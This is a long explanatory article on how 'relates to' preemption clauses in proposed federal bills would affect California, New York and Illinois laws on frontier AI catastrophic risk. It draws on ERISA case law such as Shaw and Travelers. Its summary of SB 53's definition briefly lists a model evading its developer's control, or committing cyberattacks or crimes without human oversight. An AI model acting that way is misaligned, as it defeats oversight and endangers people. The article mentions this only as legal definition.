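# How "relates to" preemption clauses would affect state laws on frontier AI risk

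## Federal preemption and the state laws on frontier AI

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The federal and state governments can regulate the same company, but the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires judges to follow it over any conflicting state law.

Federal preemption of state AI laws became a live issue in 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the catastrophic risks of the most advanced AI models, while Congress has enacted nothing comparable. Members of Congress have instead proposed bills that would override some or all of the state laws. Some of these bills contain a relates-to clause, which would override any state law "relating to" AI or some part of it. How much state law such a clause would override depends on how judges read the phrase. They have mostly interpreted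 it in cases under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs workplace pensions and benefits and has used the words "relate to" for five decades. No relates-to clause on AI was law in early December 2026, so any account of how one would affect the state laws is a forecast.

### Express, field and conflict preemption

Preemption is express when Congress writes a clause into a statute to override state law. ERISA's preemption clause, for example, supersedes state laws that "relate to" any employee benefit plan. Disputes over such clauses are mostly about how broadly their wording applies.

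Field preemption does not require explicit preemption language. It applies where Congress has regulated an area so thoroughly that it has left no room for state rules, even rules that agree with federal policy. The CyberWire's *Policy Deep Dive* lists Arizona v. United States (2012), an immigration case, among the Supreme Court's notable preemption rulings. The Court held that Congress had filled the field of registering foreign nationals, so Arizona could not make it a state crime to go without federal registration papers.

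Conflict preemption applies where a company or person cannot obey both state and federal law, or where the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. In the Arizona case, for example, the state had made it a crime for unauthorized immigrants to look for work. Congress had chosen to penalize employers rather than workers, so the Court found that the state crime obstructed the federal scheme.

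Without a new statute, only the two implied kinds of preemption, field and conflict, are available against state AI laws, and both are weak. The law firm Ropes & Gray thinks the Trump administration is most likely to use conflict preemption, but notes that there is no federal AI framework for a state law to conflict with. That gap explains much of the interest in an express preemption clause.

### How a preemption claim reaches court

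As Ropes & Gray stresses, a company must keep obeying a state AI law until a court invalidates it, so someone has to bring the preemption question to court. The simplest way is to raise preemption as a defense. If a state attorney general sued an AI developer for a penalty, the developer could argue that federal law had already displaced the state statute.

A company can also sue before a state enforces its law. The Eleventh Amendment generally bars private suits against states, but under the doctrine of Ex parte Young a company can sue the official who enforces the law if that official has real authority to enforce it and the threat of enforcement is credible. In July 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Minnesota's attorney general over a ban on software that generates fake nude images of people, relying on the First Amendment rather than preemption. According to the case tracker AI Challenge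 Watch's page *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, xAI asked for emergency relief nearly three months after the governor signed the ban and three days before it took effect, and the judge refused mainly because of the delay. In September he also denied a preliminary injunction, and xAI appealed. A developer that waits for someone else to test a federal preemption clause may also be refused emergency relief because of the delay.

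The Justice Department can challenge a state AI law by supporting a private party in an existing case or by suing the state in the name of the United States. It brought such suits in recent years against Texas and Iowa over immigration laws and against Missouri over a law declaring federal gun regulations invalid. State immunity does not block these suits, but the government must still show standing, meaning a concrete stake in the dispute. Ropes & Gray think courts may examine standing closely in an AI case as long as there is no national standard to defend. A state may also sue another state over its AI law if it can show that the law injures the suing state or its citizens, though such a suit is less likely.

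### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

Most of the vocabulary in the state laws comes from California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a "foundation model" as an AI model with broad training data, general-purpose output and the ability to adapt to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

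Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
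- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and a fall in a company's share value does not count as damage. It also does not cover a biased hiring program or a chatbot that gives one person dangerous medical advice. A federal preemption clause about catastrophic risk would therefore cover a very different set of state laws than one about AI.

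### The three state laws in December 2026

The three statutes put similar duties on developers. Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, including deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or from loss of control of a model. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers. New York and Illinois require large developers to file ownership statements with a state agency (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit.

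| Law | Signed | In force | Enforcer | Largest civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Department of Financial Services, at least for some provisions | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

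Only California's law is in force. According to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, with an agreement that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments as bringing the act into line with California's law. The amendments also gave the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, broad power to write rules.

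The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, copies most of California's definitions word for word. It adds a $1,000 daily penalty for developers who fail to file the ownership statement. Under both the California and Illinois texts, smaller companies that cross the computing threshold have duties, but only large frontier developers face the million-dollar penalties.

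Connecticut also enacted an AI statute, SB 5, in 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it requires employers who file mass-layoff notices to tell the state whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) counts Illinois as the third state with transparency, safety and reporting duties for large AI developers, after California and New York.

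Two provisions of SB 53 deal directly with preemption. The first makes the act inapplicable to the extent that federal law preempts it, but leaves open how far that is. The second is a small "relates to" clause, which cancels city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that are "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" in their management of catastrophic risk. The word "specifically" narrows the clause considerably, and ERISA's clause has no equivalent.

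### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on December 11, 2025, after Congress had twice declined to preempt state AI laws by statute. The order cannot itself preempt state laws. Preemptive force comes from the Constitution, acts of Congress, and regulations that Congress has authorized an agency to issue, whereas an executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, made this point about a leaked draft and added that the draft did not purport to preempt anything.

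What the order could do was put federal agencies to work. It told the Attorney General to set up a group to sue states, and the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo of January 9, created it. The task force's sole responsibility is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the administration's policy, on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are "otherwise unlawful". (The department formed another AI task force in November 2026, but Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, describes its work as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, which is a different job.)

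The interstate commerce argument needs no federal statute, so it is separate from preemption. It relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that states may not unduly restrict trade between states even where Congress has not legislated. Bullock expects it to fail against the frontier laws. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives unless it purposely favors in-state business, and the frontier laws treat developers alike wherever they are based. Opponents of these laws, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, prefer an older test from 1970, under which a law is invalid if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Bullock replies that a judge would then have to overrule a legislature on whether a safety law makes people safer, which courts rarely want to do. This seems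 right where the evidence on benefits is disputed, though a badly drafted law could still be challenged.

The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". Congress has not clearly given either agency power over AI development, which weakens both routes. The communications statute allows some preemption for telecommunications services, but AI models do not appear to be such services. States already enforce their own consumer protection laws alongside the FTC's.

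Federal funding may prove the stronger source of pressure on states. The order told the Commerce Department to specify when states with restrictive AI laws would lose certain broadband grants. It is unsettled whether this is lawful. Bullock notes that in November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island struck down similar conditions, which tied transportation grants to immigration enforcement. But the threat of losing funds can influence states before any court rules on it. According to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, Tennessee legislators gutted a frontier AI bill after the White House intervened, and a liability bill in Missouri met resistance because $900 million in broadband funds was at stake. Illinois went ahead with its legislation despite the pressure.

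Finally, the order called for draft legislation, and the administration has been moving toward that approach. In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, welcomed the shift because lawsuits can challenge only one state law at a time and the plaintiff has to prove each one unconstitutional.

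### What courts have decided so far

The task force's first case concerned discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to block a Colorado law that required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to guard against "algorithmic discrimination", and the Justice Department joined two weeks later. The department's complaint rested on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, so it did not test preemption.

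Jung writes that the court then fully blocked enforcement within days, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes a narrower pause, in which Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court decided a later motion for an injunction. Neither describes a ruling on whether the law was valid. Colorado had repealed it by July, when Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a new federal proposal still singled it out.

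At least one court has accepted a preemption claim against a state law on AI-generated content. In August 2025 a federal judge in California held that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, preempted a state statute requiring large platforms to remove or label deceptive election deepfakes. Because Section 230 protects platforms that host content, the ruling gives little guidance on whether federal law preempts a developer's duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident. As far as public reports show, no court has yet ruled on a preemption challenge to SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, and the Justice Department has not sued over SB 53, the only one of the three that companies already have to obey.

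## The preemption clauses Congress has considered

What happens to the state frontier laws depends mainly on what Congress enacts. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and several of the most prominent drafts would override state law.

Every preemption clause has a trigger, the words that tie a state law to a subject ("relating to", "regulating"), and an object, the subject itself. Most clauses also have exceptions, often in a saving clause that exempts some state laws. Some clauses expire after a few years. Some would replace state duties with federal ones, while others would remove the state duties without replacing them.

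### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

The first serious attempt was section 43201(c) of the House's 2025 tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. This wording was narrower than "relating to", because the clause applied only to laws that regulated AI. But it covered a very broad range of systems, including much of the ordinary software that companies use to screen job applicants or price loans.

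States could have kept laws that mainly made AI easier to deploy, provisions with criminal penalties, and generally applicable laws (roughly, laws that do not single out AI) if they treated AI like other systems doing comparable work. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) reads the moratorium as covering every state AI law that was not generally applicable. SB 53, which California enacted that September, applies only to AI developers, so the state probably could not have enforced it until 2035. The section created no federal safety duty in exchange, and its only other substantive provision gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems.

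Senate Republicans tried to save the ban by making it a funding condition. Mintz's *Trump Signs EO on AI Cybersecurity and Senate Floats New Approach* describes a version under which states that regulated AI would have lost federal broadband money. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state AI laws through the annual defense bill, but gave up in December, shortly before the president signed his executive order. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* describes opposition from state lawmakers of both parties, parents, faith leaders and unions. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, called the measure "controversial" and suggested that a compromise might preserve state authority in some areas.

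### Two bills built on "relate to"

Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who sponsored the amendment that killed the moratorium, later drafted a much narrower preemption clause. According to the Office of Sen. Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, section 4 would preempt state rules "related to the regulation of frontier AI developers" in the management of catastrophic risk. This is nearly the wording of SB 53's clause on local rules, but without "specifically", so it could also cover laws that affect catastrophic risk only indirectly. However, the summary may paraphrase loosely, and a court would interpret the statute's own words.

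Blackburn's draft would put a good deal in place of the state laws:

- Large frontier developers would have to write risk protocols, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security.
- Developers of advanced systems could not deploy them until they had complied with an Energy Department evaluation program.
- The US Attorney General, state attorneys general and private parties could sue developers over defective AI systems.

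Section 24 would preserve generally applicable law, including common law (judge-made rules such as negligence) and sector-specific regulation that happens to cover AI. The summary includes no expiry date. The draft has not reached a vote.

A late 2025 House version of the Kids Online Safety Act had a broader "relates to" clause. The bill requires online platforms to protect minors, and the clause would have canceled state laws that relate to the act's provisions. Nearly any state rule on children's use of social media would relate to something in the act.

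On June 29, 2026, the House passed a larger package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, without that wording. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), the bill would preempt state laws only to the extent that they conflict with it, leaving a "federal floor" on which states can build. A state law that gave parents additional controls over their children's accounts might survive, while the earlier wording would probably have preempted it. The bill also expressly preserves state contract, tort and product liability law. It went to the Senate, where the Research Service expects preemption to be debated again.

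### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed clauses are in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. Section 121 of the draft (*The Great American AI Act*, 2026, published by Trahan's office) would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", a much narrower trigger than "relating to". The draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment, such as training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

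The exceptions were broad too. The draft exempted laws of general applicability, common-law remedies, and state rules on activities "occurring upon or after" deployment. A state could have argued that the last exception covered a transparency report due on the day of release, which might have spared part of SB 53. The section would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, and states could presumably then have resumed enforcing any laws still on the books.

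In exchange, developers would have had new federal duties. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary* lists safety frameworks, audits by federally licensed organizations, and incident reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Employees who suffered retaliation for reporting violations could have recovered double back pay.

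The draft's main flaw was that its preemption covered the development of any AI model, while its federal safety duties applied only to frontier developers. A state could not have required a small company to test a medical model before release, and no equivalent federal duty would have applied. Bullock called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it harmful on balance. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, objected that the draft would block even light-touch state rules on transparency and evaluation.

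Over seven weeks, the sponsors rewrote the bill as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, whose preemption clause works differently. Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), also published by the office of Rep. Trahan, bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. The clause has no expiry date.

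The bill would leave states free to:

- enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers;
- regulate people and companies that use AI, so long as they put no substantive obligations on developers over how models are built or released;
- protect minors from harms that arise from the use of AI;
- set rules for their own governments' purchase and use of AI.

The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of statutes the sponsors want to displace. The act's text is less clear, because "new" could mean any obligation beyond what federal law requires, or only an obligation that a state creates after the act passes. SB 53 is already in force, so on the second reading California could keep it. The words "adopt or enforce" favor the first reading, because a ban on enforcement makes most sense if it covers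 existing laws. The summary also supports the first reading, but courts differ on how much weight such documents deserve.

The incident-reporting area is also wider than its heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting", suggests. Part of it covers reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without requiring that the model be a frontier model or that the danger be catastrophic. The clause might therefore preempt a state law requiring chatbot companies to report harm to adult users, even though the clause's supporters describe it as limited to catastrophic risk. A court could use the heading to narrow the text, but Congress could avoid the dispute by adding a few words.

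The phrase "relating to" does appear elsewhere in the bill. Section 5 gives the licensed organizations that assess the largest developers' safety immunity from claims under state and federal law for losses "caused by, arising out of, relating to, or resulting from" a catastrophic risk in a model they have assessed. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence.

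The federal duties are more demanding than those in the state laws. Large frontier developers would have to write and follow a safety framework that met federal minimum requirements, and an independent auditor would check their compliance every year. The threshold for a large developer is $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, so it could include a heavily funded company that earns too little to count as "large" under SB 53. The very largest developers would also need a licensed organization to judge whether, with their safeguards in place, a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

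The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. None of the three state laws gives a state official that power. State attorneys general who opted in could enforce the bill's main duties in court. The bill leaves a timing gap because its preemption section has no delayed start, while federal officials would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for frameworks.

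The bill also dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, called them the draft's best-designed provision. Three members from each party sponsored the bill. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House sent it on July 23 to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and to other committees for the parts within their jurisdiction.

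### The Senate talks and the November election

In the Senate, Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes Reuters' September reporting on it. The bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court.

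Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. The draft would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published its text, so the preemption clause's trigger, object and exceptions are unknown. It is impossible to say whether the clause would cancel a few laws or hundreds.

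*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) called the bill the most likely vehicle for action that year but reported disputes over how far it should go. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) cast doubt on whether the senators would introduce a bill before the November election. On October 7 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own principles for federal AI law, which include a federal role in testing (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, Roll Call, 2026).

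Democrats then won both chambers and will control them from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard has become more possible. Bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

| Clause | Trigger | Object | Expires | Federal duties in exchange | Status in early December 2026 |
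|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" | AI models, AI systems, automated decision systems | After 10 years | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Blackburn draft (summary only) | "related to" | Regulation of frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk | No date given | Risk protocols, transparency reports, reports to Homeland Security | No vote |
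| Kids Online Safety Act, early House version | "relates to" | The act's own provisions | No | Platform duties to protect minors | House passed the KIDS Act instead |
| KIDS Act | "conflict" | The act's own provisions | No | Platform duties to protect minors | Passed the House; awaiting Senate action |
| Great American AI Act draft | "specifically regulating" | Development of any AI model | After 3 years | Frameworks, audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Sponsors replaced it with the FRONTIER Act |
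| FRONTIER Act | "imposes new substantive obligations" | Developers' risk disclosure, outside audits, incident reporting | No | Frameworks, audits, incident reports, emergency orders | In House committees |
| Senate draft | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Duty of care; power to block releases | Talks stalled in September |

### The argument over one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that AI models are national products. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks cross state lines, and that only a bipartisan framework could survive changes of Congress and president. In a statement on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases, Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called for uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork".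 Companies would also save the cost of tracking many different laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found that states disagree on key definitions and on scope, both of which have held up legislation before.

The patchwork argument is stronger for state AI laws in general than for the three frontier laws, which already resemble one another closely. A developer that met Illinois's audit requirement would already have done most of what the other two states require. The remaining differences, mainly in filings, deadlines and penalties, look manageable for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Still, the next state does not have to copy California, and supporters of preemption can reasonably say that Congress should act before the laws diverge.

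Opponents doubt that Congress would replace the state laws it cancels, and a state barred from legislating cannot respond when a new danger appears. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that campaigned against the 2025 proposals, accepts only narrow, conditional preemption. It also wants the government to provide independent checks on developers at first, because no private market for them exists yet. The FRONTIER Act relies on such a market, although its emergency orders would give the government a backstop. The LessWrong essay calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal replacement might not survive review.

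Safety groups disagree about how much federal protection is enough. A group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act was better received. Public Knowledge endorsed it after the sponsors narrowed its preemption, according to another Capitol Releases page, and Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now called it the strongest federal frontier AI bill so far, though not perfect (Capitol Releases).

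These reactions suggest that much of the opposition is to the terms of preemption. The moratorium offered no safety rules in exchange and got one vote in the Senate, while a narrower clause with federal duties attached won sponsors from both parties and the support of a former opponent. This evidence is limited because the House has not voted on the FRONTIER Act, but it suggests that a clause about catastrophic risk is more likely than a general ban on state AI laws.

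### Two test clauses

The real drafts differ in many ways at once, so the forecasts below use two simpler sample clauses written for this reference. No member of Congress has proposed either in these words.

The narrow test clause reads, "No state may enforce a law relating to the management of catastrophic risk by frontier developers." Its object resembles the one in Blackburn's summary.

The broad test clause reads, "No state may enforce a law relating to artificial intelligence models or systems." Its subject is similar to the moratorium's, but it replaces "regulating" with ERISA's broader "relating to" wording.

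Neither test clause has a saving clause or an expiry date. Most real bills would include exceptions, so the test clauses show how far "relating to" reaches without them. They probably also reach further than the likeliest bill would, because the Obernolte-Trahan bills avoid "relating to" as their main trigger, and courts generally read triggers such as "specifically regulating" more narrowly. But drafters still often use "relating to", and the Senate's text could too.

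The two clauses share a trigger, so any difference in their results comes from the object. A law that makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework relates to both objects, while a law against biased hiring software relates only to the broad one. Under the narrow clause, but not the broad one, a state could also regulate a company whose models all fall below 10^26 operations, even if the state were worried about a catastrophe.

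The two clauses also raise different hard cases. Under the narrow clause, lawyers would argue about whether a law concerns catastrophic risk. A statute that protects every employee who reports a crime, for example, also protects an AI engineer who reports a dangerous model. Under the broad clause, the connection to AI would often be obvious, and the difficulty would be finding a limit. Cars, hospitals and banks all use AI systems, so a literal reading would threaten ordinary traffic, medical and lending laws that Congress probably did not mean to cancel. Judges would have to set a narrower limit, and it is uncertain where, so the broad clause would cancel more laws but its exact reach is harder to predict.

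### The verdict scale

Each forecast takes one kind of state duty and one test clause, and gives one of five verdicts:

- **Falls**: existing precedent points clearly to preemption, and the state has no strong counterargument.
- **Probably falls**: the developer has the better argument, but a reasonable court could side with the state.
- **Contested**: both sides have strong arguments, and different courts could well disagree.
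- **Probably survives**: the state has the better argument, but a reasonable court could side with the developer.
- **Survives**: existing precedent points clearly against preemption.

A court could strike down one provision of a statute and leave the others in force. SB 53, for instance, contains framework, reporting and whistleblower provisions.

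## How the Supreme Court narrowed "relate to" in ERISA

Both test clauses take their "relate to" wording from ERISA. The Supreme Court at first put very few limits on those words. In 1995 it began asking what Congress wanted ERISA's clause to achieve, and as a result many state laws that affect benefit plans only indirectly have survived. These cases produced two tests, and a judge interpreting the same words in an AI statute would probably start with them.

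### What ERISA regulates

Congress passed ERISA to protect workers from badly run benefit plans. FindLaw's *The Evolving Standard for ERISA Preemption of State Law* gives the example of the Studebaker car plant, which closed in 1963. More than ten thousand employees could not collect their pensions because the plan was underfunded.

ERISA covers pension plans, which provide retirement income, and welfare plans, which provide benefits such as medical care, disability pay and apprenticeship training. Employers don't have to offer either, but those that do must follow federal rules on reporting and disclosure. The people who manage a plan owe its members fiduciary duties, meaning they must act loyally and carefully on the members' behalf. Pension plans must also meet federal standards for funding and for when a worker's pension rights become permanent. ERISA has its own system of lawsuits and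 criminal penalties to enforce these requirements.

Most of these rules govern how employers run a plan, not how generous it is. The 1974 act required employers to pay benefits according to the plan's documents but let them decide which illnesses a health plan would cover. States therefore had good reason to legislate on coverage, but when the preemption clause overrode a state mandate, there was often no federal mandate to take its place.

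### The wording of section 514

Under the main clause of section 514, ERISA's preemption provision (29 U.S.C. § 1144), ERISA "shall supersede any and all State laws" to the extent that they "now or hereafter relate to any employee benefit plan". "State laws" includes court decisions and agency rules as well as statutes, so the clause can also block a lawsuit based on judge-made law.

Section 514's saving clause preserves "any law of any State which regulates insurance, banking, or securities", but a benefit plan may not be "deemed to be an insurance company or other insurer" for the purposes of state insurance law. An employer can either buy health insurance for its workers or pay their medical bills from its own funds (self-funding). A state can regulate the insurance policy that a plan buys, but it cannot regulate a self-funded plan as an insurer.

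Massachusetts, for example, required health insurance policies to include minimum mental-health benefits. In Metropolitan Life v. Massachusetts (1985), the Supreme Court accepted that this law related to benefit plans but upheld it under the saving clause as insurance regulation. Plans that bought insurance had to buy the mental-health coverage, while self-funded plans could leave it out. In Rush Prudential v. Moran (2002), the Court also relied on the saving clause to uphold an Illinois law on outside medical review of HMO decisions.

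Another exception covers "any generally applicable criminal law of a State", so state prosecutors can bring ordinary theft charges against a manager who steals from a pension fund. Section 514 has no matching exception for generally applicable civil laws, such as tax law, property law and hospital regulation. That is a large part of why courts had to find a limit in the words "relate to" themselves.

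Congress has also amended the section several times. In 1983 it exempted Hawaii's Prepaid Health Care Act, and added that this should not be a precedent for exempting any other state's law. In 1984 it exempted certain court orders in family cases, which can assign part of a worker's pension to a former spouse. In 2006 it expressly preempted state laws that would "directly or indirectly prohibit or restrict" automatic enrollment in retirement savings plans. Congress evidently did not trust the general clause to produce the results it wanted in these cases.

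### Shaw: the ordinary meaning

The Supreme Court first defined "relate to" in *Shaw v. Delta Air Lines, Inc.* (1983). New York's Human Rights Law barred employers from discriminating on the basis of pregnancy, including in their benefit plans. Its Disability Benefits Law required them to pay sick-leave benefits to employees who could not work because of pregnancy. Delta and other airlines, the computer maker Burroughs and the insurer Metropolitan Life had plans that did not cover pregnancy.

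In 1976 the Supreme Court had ruled that excluding pregnancy from a benefit plan was not sex discrimination under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. Congress overturned that ruling with a statute that took effect in April 1979. For the period before then, the companies argued that ERISA displaced New York's stricter rules.

Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for a unanimous Court, drew on a law dictionary to give "relate to" its ordinary meaning. Under that reading, a state law relates to a benefit plan if it has a "connection with" the plan or makes "reference to" it. Both New York laws easily met this definition, since one controlled what employers could leave out of their plans and the other required them to pay particular benefits.

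Blackmun also explained why the Court would not read the phrase more narrowly. If it covered only laws aimed at benefit plans, Congress would not have needed to exempt generally applicable criminal laws. (This argument should worry anyone who drafts exceptions to a preemption clause, because exempting one kind of general law may persuade a court that the clause covers all the others.) The drafting history also supported the broad reading. The House and Senate had each passed a narrower clause tied to the subjects that ERISA regulates, but the committee that reconciled the two bills chose the broader wording. Senator Jacob Javits told his colleagues that the narrower versions had "raised the possibility of endless litigation".

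Even so, neither New York law fell completely:

- Federal civil rights law relies on state agencies to handle some complaints, and section 514 does not let ERISA impair other federal laws. New York could therefore still enforce the Human Rights Law against benefit practices that federal law also prohibited.
- ERISA does not cover plans that employers maintain solely to comply with state disability insurance laws. New York could therefore require employers to maintain a separate disability plan.
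- The Human Rights Law's rules on hiring, promotion and salary were unaffected, because the clause displaces a state law only "insofar as" it relates to a benefit plan.

In a footnote, the Court accepted that some state laws would affect plans in "too tenuous, remote, or peripheral a manner" to relate to them. It declined to say where to draw the line.

### Travelers: a limit on "relate to"

For the next decade the Court rarely found that a state law fell outside the clause. It called the clause "deliberately expansive" in Pilot Life v. Dedeaux (1987), a case about an insurance claim, and read it just as broadly in Ingersoll-Rand v. McClendon (1990), a case about a fired worker's lawsuit. Also in 1990, it struck down a Pennsylvania law that stopped health plans from reclaiming their costs when a member won compensation for an injury, because a national plan would have had to calculate its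 benefits differently in Pennsylvania. Two years later it struck down a District of Columbia law, holding that the law's specific reference to ERISA plans was enough on its own.

Lower courts followed. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, had once limited preemption to state laws that purport to regulate the terms of benefit plans. It dropped that limit after *Ingersoll-Rand*, and in 1994 held that ERISA preempted part of New York's system for setting hospital prices. The Supreme Court reviewed that decision in *New York State Conference of Blue Cross & Blue Shield Plans v. Travelers Insurance Co.* (1995).

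Under the New York system, a hospital's basic rate was the average cost of treating the patient's medical problem. Patients with Blue Cross and Blue Shield coverage paid that rate. Patients with commercial insurance paid 13 percent more, which the hospital kept. For the year ending in March 1993, they paid a further 11 percent to the state, for a total of 24 percent above the basic rate. Health maintenance organizations (HMOs), which provide care to members for a regular fee, paid the state up to 9 percent of their monthly hospital charges, depending on how many Medicaid patients they enrolled.

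New York imposed the surcharges to help Blue Cross and Blue Shield compete, because it accepted many people whom commercial insurers would have rejected as too risky. The commercial insurers argued that the surcharges made the policies they sold to ERISA plans more expensive, and that New York was deliberately steering the plans' choices. Two lower courts agreed.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice David Souter admitted that the clause was "clearly expansive", but he pointed out that "relate to" has no natural stopping point, quoting the novelist Henry James's phrase "relations stop nowhere". Read literally, "insofar as they relate" would limit nothing and leave no room for the presumption against preemption, the starting assumption that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers. Shaw's definition had the same problem, because connections are endless too.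 Souter concluded that the Court had to go beyond the "unhelpful text" and look at ERISA's objectives.

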